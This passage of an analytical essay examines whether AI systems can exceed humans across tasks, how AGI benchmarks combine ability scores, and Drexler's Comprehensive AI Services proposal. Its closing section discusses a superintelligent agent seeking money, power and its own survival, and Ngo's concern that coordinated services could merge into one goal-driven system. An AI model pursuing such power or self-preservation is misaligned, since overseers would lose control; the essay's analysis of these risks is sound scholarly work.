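The two explanations differ on whether fixing one weakness should improve other abilities. If a model reads clocks badly because it has seen too few pictures of clocks, its developers can train it on more of them, but that may do nothing for other tasks. If it fails at long projects because it doesn't notice its own mistakes, more practice at each kind of project may help only a little, while getting better at noticing mistakes would help with all of them. The same model could easily have both problems.

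### Which predictions have held

The general capacity view predicts that scores on unlike tasks will be positively correlated, even among models of the same age. This has held so far. It also predicts that the pattern will extend to unfamiliar kinds of test, which is true of some and apparently not of others. Its strongest prediction is that work on one ability will improve the rest. Leaderboards can't test this because developers work on many abilities at once. A better test would be to train copies of the same model on different skills and see which other skills improve.

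Language models' scores on different tasks are correlated, as people's are, so the bundle view is wrong if it means that the scores are independent. A weaker version, that abilities are partly separate and developers improve them one by one, predicts that models will be uneven and that different companies' models will have different strengths. Both predictions are correct, although the differences between companies are small compared with the general factor.

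The learning view predicts that success on familiar kinds of test will overstate how well a model learns something new. In July 2026 this looked right. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), introducing a test based on a complex board game, commented that AI seems to struggle to learn from experience. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 made the prediction look less secure. Proponents of the learning view should put several tests of learning in the same table as the ordinary benchmarks. If the scores still rose together after adjustment for release date, the distinction between having skills and acquiring them would matter less for comparing models than Chollet thought.

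In the contingent world, superhuman machines would be possible but expensive, as with an ensemble of narrow methods. AI systems would pass human level first on tasks that earn money or appear on well-known benchmarks, and could stay below it for a long time on tasks where nobody pays for improvement. In the deep world, they would improve on those tasks along with the rest.

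## Whether every task leaves room above the best human

Whether AI systems improve at all tasks together or at one task at a time, they can surpass the best human at a task only if that person's performance falls short of the best possible. This gap is the task's headroom. Noughts and crosses has none, because people can already play it perfectly. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten expected nearly every other task to have headroom, based on an argument from evolution.

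### The argument from evolution

Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Performance at the task lies on a scale, and nothing makes the scale end at the best human.
2. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, under limits on the brain's energy use, its size and the speed of its neurons. It did not favour performance at this task for its own sake.
3. Selection for one thing would produce the best possible performance at another only by coincidence.
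4. So something could probably perform better than the best human.

There is plenty of evidence that energy and childbirth limited the human brain. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) reports that the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and 60 per cent in newborns. Babies' heads also had to fit through a birth canal that walking upright keeps narrow. For ancestors who often went hungry, the extra energy a better brain needed could outweigh its benefits. Engineers can house a bigger machine in a bigger building and buy more electricity to run it.

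According to *Less is More* (2025), the brain's energy supply also limits working memory and how often neurons can fire. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of steps per second. The chip's overall advantage is smaller than this difference in speed, because the brain has nearly a hundred billion neurons working at once. Still, thinking doesn't seem to require parts as slow as neurons.

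Our ancestors also had no use for many of the skills that interest us now. Bostrom and colleagues think there has been little selection specifically for mathematics or literacy, as opposed to a general ability to learn. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that people can do science only by repurposing a reasoning ability that evolved for survival. Humans have had little time to adapt since these skills became useful. Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, suggests that we are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and filled this niche because we got there first.

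Even if humans owe their success to intelligence, selection need not have increased it until any more would be of little use. Selection favours greater intelligence only when it leads to more surviving children, despite the extra food it requires and the riskier births. Clever people also share their inventions with neighbours who bore none of those burdens, so selection may have favoured intelligence less than its benefit to the group would suggest.

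The argument's weak point is its claim about coincidence. Nobody evolved to play noughts and crosses, yet children play it perfectly, because it is easy enough to master with a general ability to learn. The argument therefore applies only to tasks that are hard for people. Even on those tasks, the best performers have usually practised for years with good teachers, which brings them closer to the best possible performance than evolution alone would.

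The argument also doesn't show how much room for improvement there is or how hard it would be to use. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder. Past a certain point the ball is nearly a sphere, and further improvement is marginal. On this view, as Towell reports it, people already learn from experience almost as efficiently as possible, and tools can give them most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory. In 2019, however, Chollet saw no reason to assume that human efficiency was the limit. People's lead over machines on the ARC puzzles used to support this view of human efficiency. Machines have since closed most of that gap, though they needed far more training data.

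Towell replies that a notebook can hold 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only a handful at once. A protein's shape depends on thousands of simultaneous interactions, which is why people failed to predict it for decades and AlphaFold succeeded. This is a good reply if the comparison is with unaided people, but Chollet could count AlphaFold as a human tool because people built it.

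There must be some limit to how fast anything can learn. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that no intelligence could work out everything from almost no data, because its inferences must be based on something. Genewein and colleagues explain that the theory behind AIXI includes a learner that makes the fewest possible prediction mistakes on average across all computable environments. Nobody knows how far people fall short of that learner on the tasks they care about.

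### Games and lotteries

In the UK's main lottery, every ticket has the same chance of winning the jackpot, about one in 45 million, and intelligence can't improve it. In 2023 two mathematicians worked out a set of 27 tickets that guarantees at least one prize. They bought the set for £54 and won three free entries in a later draw, all of which lost. If the standard is money, the best strategy is usually not to play, and millions of people already follow it.

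People can be far below a task's known ceiling. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. Some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves, and no grandmaster could find them unaided. In these positions we can see how much room there is above human play by comparing a human's move with the best one, instead of inferring it from evolution.

Nobody has solved the full game of chess, but ratings show that there is a lot of room above the best human. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, while the strongest chess programs are rated around 3,600. With a gap of about 700 rating points, the stronger player should score about 98 per cent in games between the two. This percentage is approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another. Goldfeder and colleagues add that writing a program much stronger than Carlsen is no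 longer particularly difficult.

### When the information runs out

Some tasks have a ceiling because nobody has the necessary facts. A weather forecaster starts from imperfect measurements, and in a chaotic system small errors grow. Suppose the error doubles every two days. Measuring ten times more precisely would then delay the same size of error by less than seven days, and another tenfold improvement would add the same delay again. A superintelligence with only today's measurements would face the same problem.

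People can be further below such a ceiling than they seem. The US National Hurricane Center's forecasters are specialists who consult many computer models, yet Google DeepMind's model predicted the tracks of the 2025 season's storms better than the centre's official forecasts did. So better track forecasts were possible despite chaos, and there may be room for further improvement.

Sometimes the information needed for a task is available, but people can't use it. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists tasks that narrow AI systems could already do and that he thinks no human could learn, such as telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes, or recovering a password from the sound of typing. Before those systems existed, people might reasonably have thought that a retinal photograph couldn't show whether someone smokes, so we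 can't always tell by introspection whether a task is impossible for any system or only for humans.

### Humour and care

Humour is judged by how people respond, so the audience limits how good a comedian can be. If the best comedians get a laugh from seven jokes in ten, a superhuman comedian could raise that to ten at most. That still leaves a fair amount of room, and there is more if the comedian has to please every kind of audience, since someone who is hilarious in Glasgow may get few laughs in Osaka. But people would still have to be able to follow a superhuman comedian's jokes, just as they would have to be able to find their way around a superhuman city planner's streets.

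Care leaves more room above the best human than it might seem, if the standard is how well the child or patient does. Even the most devoted parent gets tired, misreads a cry and has to sleep. Some people would still say that a machine can't be motherly, however well the baby does, because motherliness requires a mother, or at least someone who loves the child. That may be reasonable to want, but it rules out machines because of what they are and doesn't limit how well a child could do in their care.

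The argument from evolution is less convincing for these tasks than for mathematics, because our ancestors' survival depended on getting on with other people and looking after children.

### Seeing and moving

Evolution probably had even longer to improve vision and movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers slowly flood. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. In 1998 Moravec expected computers to flood the peaks within half a century.

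Psychologists can measure how much room there is above human performance in perception with an "ideal observer", which *The Bayesian boom* describes as a model of the best possible performance given the available information. Burge and Geisler (2015) built one for judging speed in *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance*. They made film clips from photographs of natural scenes, each lasting about a quarter of a second, and had three people compare the speeds of two clips at a time. No clip appeared twice, so nobody could learn the answers. The ideal observer estimated speed from the same clips, using input from a simulated human eye with the same blur and slow receptors.

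The people were between 0.50 and 0.64 times as sensitive as the ideal observer. If the ideal observer could just detect a 10 per cent difference in speed, a person would need a difference of about 16 to 20 per cent. Burge and Geisler call this "nearly optimal", and a single scaling factor was enough to predict the people's results from the ideal observer's. That still leaves room for a system up to twice as sensitive. A better camera would allow greater sensitivity still, since the ideal observer was limited to the input from a human eye.

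Speed is a favourable case for finding room above the best human. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* lists visual tasks at which people do worse than they could, including some kinds of search and a fairly simple image-categorization task. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) ran four experiments in which people chose among several possible answers. Most of the information in people's sensory representation never reached the decision stage.

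People often do even worse at deliberate judgement. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* contrasts how people combine evidence from their senses, which is near-optimal, with how they guess a stranger's occupation. Suppose a shy man is either a librarian or a farmer, there are twenty farmers for every librarian, and shyness is five times as common among librarians. He is then four times as likely to be a farmer, but anyone who goes by the description alone will say librarian. This fits the argument from evolution, which implies that the oldest skills have the least headroom. The contrast could have other causes, though, such as the low stakes in laboratory experiments or the wording of the questions.

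Deliberate thought also seems to be slow. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while behaviour expresses only about ten. Critics object that this limit doesn't apply to the unconscious control of movement, which they think engages most of the neurons in the nervous system. If they are right, machines have more room to surpass people in reasoning than in catching a ball. But a low rate doesn't necessarily mean poor results, since a brilliant chess move conveys only about five bits.

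Machines have recently done well at movement too. Sony's table tennis robot Ace beat elite players in April 2025 but couldn't beat professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace won matches against seven ranked professionals, including Miyuu Kihara, the world number 26. Ace isn't strictly superhuman, because it hasn't beaten the best player. It also has an equipment advantage, since it watches the ball through nine cameras placed around the court (Fortune, *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, 2026).

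A humanoid robot has already beaten the best human at running a half-marathon. It finished in 50:26, according to PBS NewsHour's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), while the human record is 57:20. Most of that advantage must come from motors and batteries, and a car could have beaten the record long ago. The cognitive part of the task is steering and pacing, which the robot did by itself. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports that a second robot of the same model, under remote control, finished in 48:19. The first robot's own decisions may therefore have slowed it by about two minutes, though one race is weak evidence.

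### Mathematics

Mathematics has no known limit close enough to stop a system from surpassing the best human mathematicians. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, but mathematicians are still far from having proved everything that can be proved.

Since evolution did little to prepare people for advanced mathematics, the argument implies a lot of room above the best human, and AI systems have begun to use it. Besides the proof about fluid flow and the cycle double cover conjecture, Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. They also mention faster ways of multiplying matrices and a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical papers, many with computer-checkable proofs.

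Being the first to prove a theorem doesn't quite show that a machine is better than the best mathematician, who may never have worked on that problem. A lack of human attention could explain one such result, but it is harder to explain hundreds that way.

A more interesting doubt is whether machines can invent new concepts. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by their co-author Lerchner that systems trained mainly on human writing can't get beyond the ideas in it. They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without first having calculus or the idea of a universal force of gravity.

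The recent proofs don't refute this hypothesis, because they answer questions people had already posed, using concepts people had already invented. But the hypothesis is about how engineers train today's systems, so it doesn't show that the best humans are already as good at the task as anything could be. People took thousands of years to get from counting to calculus, and something else could very probably have done it faster.

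### Where people still lead

Genewein and colleagues say current models are weak at learning continually from new experience, working with very long contexts and planning robustly. No machine has yet beaten the best table tennis players, and some leading models still can't reliably read a clock.

Most of these human leads probably do not mean that people are close to the best possible performance. People forget much of what they learn, and in a passage quoted by Yampolskiy, Chollet says that the human intellect is not adapted to planning more than a few years ahead. Reading a clock is different, because an attentive adult already does it almost perfectly. A machine could read clocks faster, but it could hardly be more accurate.

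### Comparing machines with ten thousand experts

Most of these comparisons are between a machine and one person. The bar that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 technology, which leaves much less room for a machine to do better. They describe such a group as roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 years of work, or 5,000 forty-year careers.

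Against that group, the results for some tasks look different. The experts could use the chess programs of 2010, which already played better than any human, so a modern program would beat them by less than it beats Carlsen. They could also pool their judgements of the film clips. If people fall short of the ideal observer because of random noise in each person's brain, averaging the judgements of ten people whose sensitivity is 0.5 would give about 0.88, and averaging thousands would close nearly all of the gap. Ten years of study would help the experts develop better methods for hurricanes, but they would have only a few days to apply them once a storm had formed.

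The first mathematical proofs by AI don't show whether a machine could beat tens of thousands of mathematicians working on a single conjecture for ten years, because people have never made such an effort.

The argument from evolution is also less useful here, because it starts from the limits of one brain, and a group can get round some of those limits by adding more brains. Copies of an AI system might plausibly share memories directly and so avoid the effort that groups waste on meetings and misunderstandings. But that is a claim about organisations, and the facts about energy and birth canals are not evidence for it.

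Genewein and colleagues considered a different definition of an ASI, as a system whose performance would barely change after adding a large group of humans to it. They think this could set a considerably higher bar, because people might use AI to greatly extend their own abilities. They also worry that it would encourage the mistaken belief that people no longer matter, when people are still needed to produce results that other people find worthwhile.

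However capable it was, an ASI would still face limits. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds:

| Limit | What it rules out or slows down |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing information takes energy |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately take as long as they take |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible |
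| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit prediction and control |
| Complexity | Some problems take impractically many steps to solve in the worst case |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop |

People face these limits too, so a limit leaves little room for improvement only where people have nearly reached it. The speed of light, for example, doesn't prevent an AI from translating better than the best human translator. Limits on computation are often less strict than they sound, because approximate answers may be good enough. A delivery firm may be unable to prove that it has found the shortest route between a thousand addresses, but it can find a very good one. Genewein and colleagues admit that their list doesn't settle whether an ASI could do particular things, such as cure ageing.

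Real time is probably the limit that would matter most often, and it is hard to reconcile with their own definition, under which an ASI would finish a task in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Finding out whether a drug prevents dementia over the ten years after people start taking it would take a superintelligence ten years too, unless someone could simulate the human body well enough to replace the trial.

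## Whether scores on separate abilities can be combined into one measure

If it is possible to outperform the best human at most tasks, a machine can surpass people at some of them and still do badly at others. Measuring its overall intelligence then requires combining the results. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them specified a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Researchers have proposed several, which combine scores in very different ways.

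### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human mental abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow skills, such as linking a name to a face. The middle layer contains broad abilities such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed, and the top layer is the general factor, *g*. Psychologists built the theory over decades by giving people many tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well. Most major IQ tests now follow it.

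*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) says the theory has about sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities, such as motor skills and touch, to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. They end up with ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten to two, reasoning about new situations and acquired knowledge, so even people who start from the same theory can choose very different lists.

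Each of the ten abilities has its own set of tasks. For example, the 10 points for storing long-term memories include 4 for learning associations, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. A tester might show the model a draft of a novel and ask the next day how it ended. The framework describes the tasks but doesn't specify the exact questions, so testers can use the best ones available at the time. As a result, two testers may give the same model different scores.

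| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

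These scores date from October 2025, and the Hendrycks and colleagues project page lists no newer models. Results on other tests show how much models have improved since then. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. These results can't be converted directly into an AGI score, but Astra's mathematics wouldn't raise the total above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics. The scale stops at the level of a very proficient educated adult, so a model that proves famous conjectures gets the same 10 points as one that is only good at algebra and calculus.

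A total of 57 also doesn't mean that developers have done 57 per cent of the work, since the remaining points could be much harder or easier to get. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect most of them to come from ordinary research and engineering. They put the chance of a score of at least 95 at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. Adam Khoja, who helped to write the definition, has since grown more confident in that forecast.

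### Google DeepMind's two schemes

The Levels of AGI scheme, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, grades performance separately from generality, so AlphaFold can score high on performance and still count as narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the scheme placed leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and that no public system had reached the next, "Competent AGI". That assessment uses evidence from 2024 and 2025, so it does not cover the models of 2026.

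The scheme still has to combine scores, because a general system reaches a level by performing at that level on *most* cognitive tasks. Suppose a system outperforms 99, 95, 60, 55 and 5 per cent of skilled adults at five tasks. If these were the only tasks, it would count as Competent, because it is above the median at four of them. Raising the 5 to 45 wouldn't change its level, though it might turn a dangerous assistant into a mediocre one.

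In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues score each cognitive faculty separately and don't calculate a total. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Testers would keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent organisation would check the questions and results. For each faculty, the testers would report the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. For example, a system might beat 99 per cent of people at memory and 30 per cent at social cognition.

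This avoids having to decide how much memory should count relative to social cognition, but someone still has to decide how to weight several memory tests when combining them into one memory score. The framework has not yet produced a profile of a real system. The paper's examples are hypothetical, and good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

The two lists of ten abilities also divide the mind quite differently. Hendrycks and colleagues list general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics as three separate abilities, and these are the three on which GPT-5 scores highest. Burnell and colleagues list none of them as a separate ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined the three into one ability and weighted the resulting eight equally, GPT-5's total would have been 47 instead of 57, and GPT-4's 19 instead of 27.

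People disagree about whether AGI has arrived partly because they define it differently. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On the 2024 and 2025 evidence, the claim held under a definition based on performance, but failed under one based on CHC and under Chollet's definition, which is based on learning.

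### When strengths make up for failures

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets a system's strengths make up for its failures. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 and still be unable to store any long-term memories, a condition they compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. Fourati instead proposes a total that falls when the scores are uneven.

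He uses the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent *p*. To calculate it, raise each score to the power *p*, average the results, and raise that average to the power 1/*p*:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more influence to the weakest scores. The formula is undefined when *p* is 0, so the geometric mean replaces it, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. Here are two invented systems, each with scores for two abilities.

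| Way of combining the scores | *p* | Scores of 60 and 60 | Scores of 100 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 60 | 44.7 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 60 | 33.3 |
| Minimum | towards −∞ | 60 | 20 |

The uneven system's geometric mean is the square root of 100 × 20, or 44.7. Its harmonic mean is 1 divided by 0.03, the average of 1/100 and 1/20, or 33.3. The even system scores 60 whatever the exponent.

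Fourati doesn't pick a single exponent. He averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which would give the uneven system about 45. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent. (He starts from an ordinary average of 58 for GPT-5, though the scores in the table above add up to 57.)

These figures are low largely because of the zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's ten published scores have a geometric mean of about 15 if the replacement is one millionth of full marks, and about 39 if it is one hundredth. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish between scores that small, so this part of the calculation depends more on the choice of replacement than on GPT-5's abilities.

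The geometric mean is more informative when no score is zero. If GPT-5 scored 30 per cent on memory storage, its ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54. Fourati makes the same point with a hypothetical successor to GPT-5. A developer who wanted a higher geometric mean would work on the model's worst ability first, which is often sensible.

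Fourati also argues that his figures agree better than the ordinary average with scores on other difficult tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, closer to his figure of 24 than to the ordinary average of 58. But percentages on different tests needn't mean the same thing, and the ordinary average would have looked more accurate if he had chosen an easier test.

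Whether one ability can make up for another depends on the job. A slow reader can compensate by starting earlier, but a surgeon can't make up for ignorance of anatomy with steady hands. Developers make up for a model's poor long-term memory by letting it keep notes or read a huge amount of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and will fail on projects that require days or weeks of accumulated context. The port of a 500,000-line codebase in under two weeks suggests that the workarounds can handle larger projects than this argument allows.

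People can also have a very low score on a single ability. After brain surgery in 1953, the American Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories of facts or events. His IQ remained above average, but he needed care for the rest of his life. A geometric mean of the ten abilities would have given him a very low total, which would be a fair guide to whether he could live alone but would understate his intelligence. A deaf mathematician would also get a very low total.

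The problem gets worse as the tasks get narrower. When Fourati takes weighted geometric means within each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 to 19 because of a zero on one task, sorting cards by an unstated rule. In later experiments, language models did better on card sorting than on the other psychological tests, so even that zero may depend on how the testers set up the task. Fourati concludes that his 24 per cent is still optimistic, but it seems more likely that strict means are suitable only for broad abilities, since almost any adult would score zero on something in a long enough list of tasks.

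### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The choice between an average and a minimum also arises within a single task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four related ones. When a model had to succeed consistently across the related questions and repeated tries, the top five averaged only 85.8 per cent. One weaker model could solve nearly all the groups at its best, but only 19 per cent reliably.

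Small error rates add up over many questions, as they do over the steps of a long job. This matters a lot for bookkeeping, where one wrong entry can spoil the accounts. It matters much less for mathematics, because one correct proof in a hundred tries is enough, and a computer can often check which try succeeded. Such work should be scored by the best result, since the average and the minimum both understate what the system can do.

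### Weights from human data

Reynolds accepts a weighted average but rejects equal weights. He argues that giving each ability 10 per cent isn't neutral, because it implies that speed matters as much as memory. A slow system can still learn over time, whereas one that retains nothing can't build on its experience.

He would base the weights mainly on how strongly each ability is related to *g* in people, with some adjustment for how much other abilities depend on that ability. In his example, which he says is only a starting point, reasoning gets 14 per cent, knowledge and mathematics 13 each, working memory and literacy 12 each, vision and hearing 8 each, storing and retrieving memories 7 each, and speed 6.

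Applied to the published scores, these weights raise GPT-5's total to 64 and GPT-4's to 30. This is an odd result, because the proposal opens with the objection that systems without memory get too much credit. The weights reduce the penalty for having no memory storage from 10 points to 7, and they give more weight to the school subjects at which GPT-5 excels.

Human data may be the wrong source for the weights used to combine abilities into one score. An ability's relation to *g* reflects how well it separates people who do well on mental tests from people who don't. Nearly every healthy adult can remember that they had a conversation yesterday, so we would learn little about anyone's *g* by testing this. But an AI assistant that couldn't do it would have a serious failing.

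Reynolds's suggestion to test systems again later is more promising. If a model scores 70 per cent on reasoning today and 30 per cent tomorrow, the first figure alone is misleading. He would check whether a system keeps what it has learned between sessions, whether it corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts, and whether its profile of scores keeps the same shape when conditions change. Because the last check uses correlation, a system whose ten scores all fell by half would pass it perfectly, so it should be paired with a check that detects such a drop.

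### Do human categories fit machines?

Human data may be a doubtful source of categories as well as weights. CHC groups tests together because the same people tend to do well on them, and machines' scores could group differently. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, calls it a category error to apply the theory to language models at all, like measuring the "athleticism" of a river by its speed. People can hold only a few items in mind at a time and gradually forget what they learn, while a language model can take in a long document all at once.

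Reddy's experiments do little to support this. One of his scoring methods requires an exact match, so a model asked for the capital of France gets no credit if it answers in a full sentence instead of the single word "Paris". A person who gave the same answer would also fail, so the fault lies in the scoring and is unrelated to whether human categories suit machines.

Burnell and colleagues have a good reply to the general objection, since their categories cover only what a system accomplishes, not how. They expect that some aspects of human cognition won't matter for machines, and that machines will have some processes people lack. If a user needs an assistant to remember yesterday's instructions, it is fair to test whether the assistant remembers them, regardless of how it does so.

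This reply works better for some uses of a score than for others. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes between using a score to describe performance on a test, attribute a capacity to a system, predict how it will do elsewhere, and guide a decision. Good evidence for one use may not be good evidence for the next. A person who can repeat ten digits backwards probably has a good working memory, which also helps with mental arithmetic and following long instructions. But a model that can repeat a thousand digits backwards may only be good at copying text. To predict anything else from its score, researchers would have to check whether models that do well on this test also do well on others, as they have done for ordinary benchmarks.

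Hendrycks and colleagues can't rely on the reply as fully as Burnell and colleagues can, because they say they are testing whether AI systems have the underlying abilities that people have. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower, which is a claim about how the parts work together. Evidence from people makes that claim plausible for people, but applying it to machines requires separate evidence, especially when engineers keep finding ways around the weak parts.

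The theory is also little help with tasks that almost everyone can do, such as counting mugs in a picture. Hendrycks and colleagues include some of these tasks, but studies of how adults differ can't show how many points each one deserves.

These disputes do not affect claim (b), that one system beats the best human at every task, because that claim does not require combining scores. But the AGI score cannot confirm it, because it gives no credit for performance beyond that of an educated adult. Beating everyone in a sample of ordinary adults would not confirm it either.

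## Whether being superhuman at each task makes one superintelligent system

Suppose that for every cognitive task, some machine beats the best human (claim (a)). Two more steps lead from there to the kind of superintelligence that people worry about or hope for. The first is from many machines to a single system that is superhuman at every task (claim (b)). The second is from tasks to whole projects of the kind that people tackle in groups (claim (c)).

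Machines that are each superhuman at one task seem easy to combine into one system. A program could read each incoming problem and pass it to the right machine, and the combined system would then beat the best human at every task on the list. If the tasks were chess, translation and medical diagnosis, the program would only have to distinguish between a chess position, a letter in Hungarian and a blood test.

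People who judge intelligence by performance alone, as the bundle view does, have no reason to care how many machines produce the performance, so they have no reason to deny that a building full of single-task machines is one system. Bostrom refused to count companies as intellects, partly because they can't hold a conversation, but that reason wouldn't exclude the building, since one of its machines would be built for conversation. A better objection, on the learning view, is that the building couldn't do any task that nobody had built a machine for.

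### Drexler's AI services

Comprehensive AI Services, a version that Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence*, deals with this objection. A service is an AI system that does a limited job, such as translating a document, with limited time and computing power. One of the jobs is to develop new services. If a customer needs something that no existing service can do, a development service trains a new one or combines existing ones. The collection can then take on any task, although no single service can. The learning happens during development, so the finished translator doesn't have to learn anything.

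Drexler imagines matching tasks to services in a space where similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region. Neural networks already turn pictures, sentences and products into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar things. If engineers did the same for tasks and services, a program could look up the service nearest to each task. A task that no service covered would go to a development service, and the first customer would have to wait. Drexler points out that the lookup is fast. An algorithm of the time could find a hundred close matches among more than ten million items in milliseconds, and Alibaba used it to recommend products. This shows that the search is feasible, but a shop can make money even if most of its recommendations are wrong, whereas a patient sent to the wrong service is worse off.

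Drexler also argues that broad ability nearly always rests on a division of labour. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers because most of what each knows is of little use to the others. Even a network trained on one job may divide it up. In one translation system, a managing component passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of thousands of small "expert" networks. During training, the experts came to specialise in different features of the text without anyone assigning those specialities. Drexler concludes that a single all-purpose system would have to reproduce this division inside itself, where it would be harder to inspect.

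Drexler is mainly interested in what follows for safety. Much of the fear of superintelligence concerns a single agent with a long-term goal, because money, power and its own survival would help it achieve almost any goal. A translation service could know a great deal of psychology and engineering and still only translate. Training it to be good and fast would remove any tendency to spend effort on other things. Services can also compete and criticise one another, so a collection of them need not behave like one agent. And if the collection can already do everything useful that a superintelligent agent could, there is less reason to build the agent. Drexler expects people to keep making the big strategic decisions, since quality matters more than speed there, and a machine that could decide well could also present good options. He doesn't think such a world would be safe, because criminals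 could use the services too, and the services would make it easier to build a dangerous agent.

Richard Ngo replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He found it plausible that services would replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that the services would stay separate. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep them. The AIs then form a combined system that makes decisions, perhaps with an instruction to maximise shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

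Ngo also worries about the overseer that coordinates the individual services. On a long project, it must do much more than route requests. It has to plan, delegate work, track results for months and revise the plan, which requires broad knowledge and thinking far ahead. Drexler wanted to keep those features out of the individual services. Ngo supposes that Drexler would split the overseer into limited services too, which would leave them disagreeing about how well a split overseer would perform. That seems right, and it means the safety argument must cover whatever coordinates the services, as well as individual services such as a translator.

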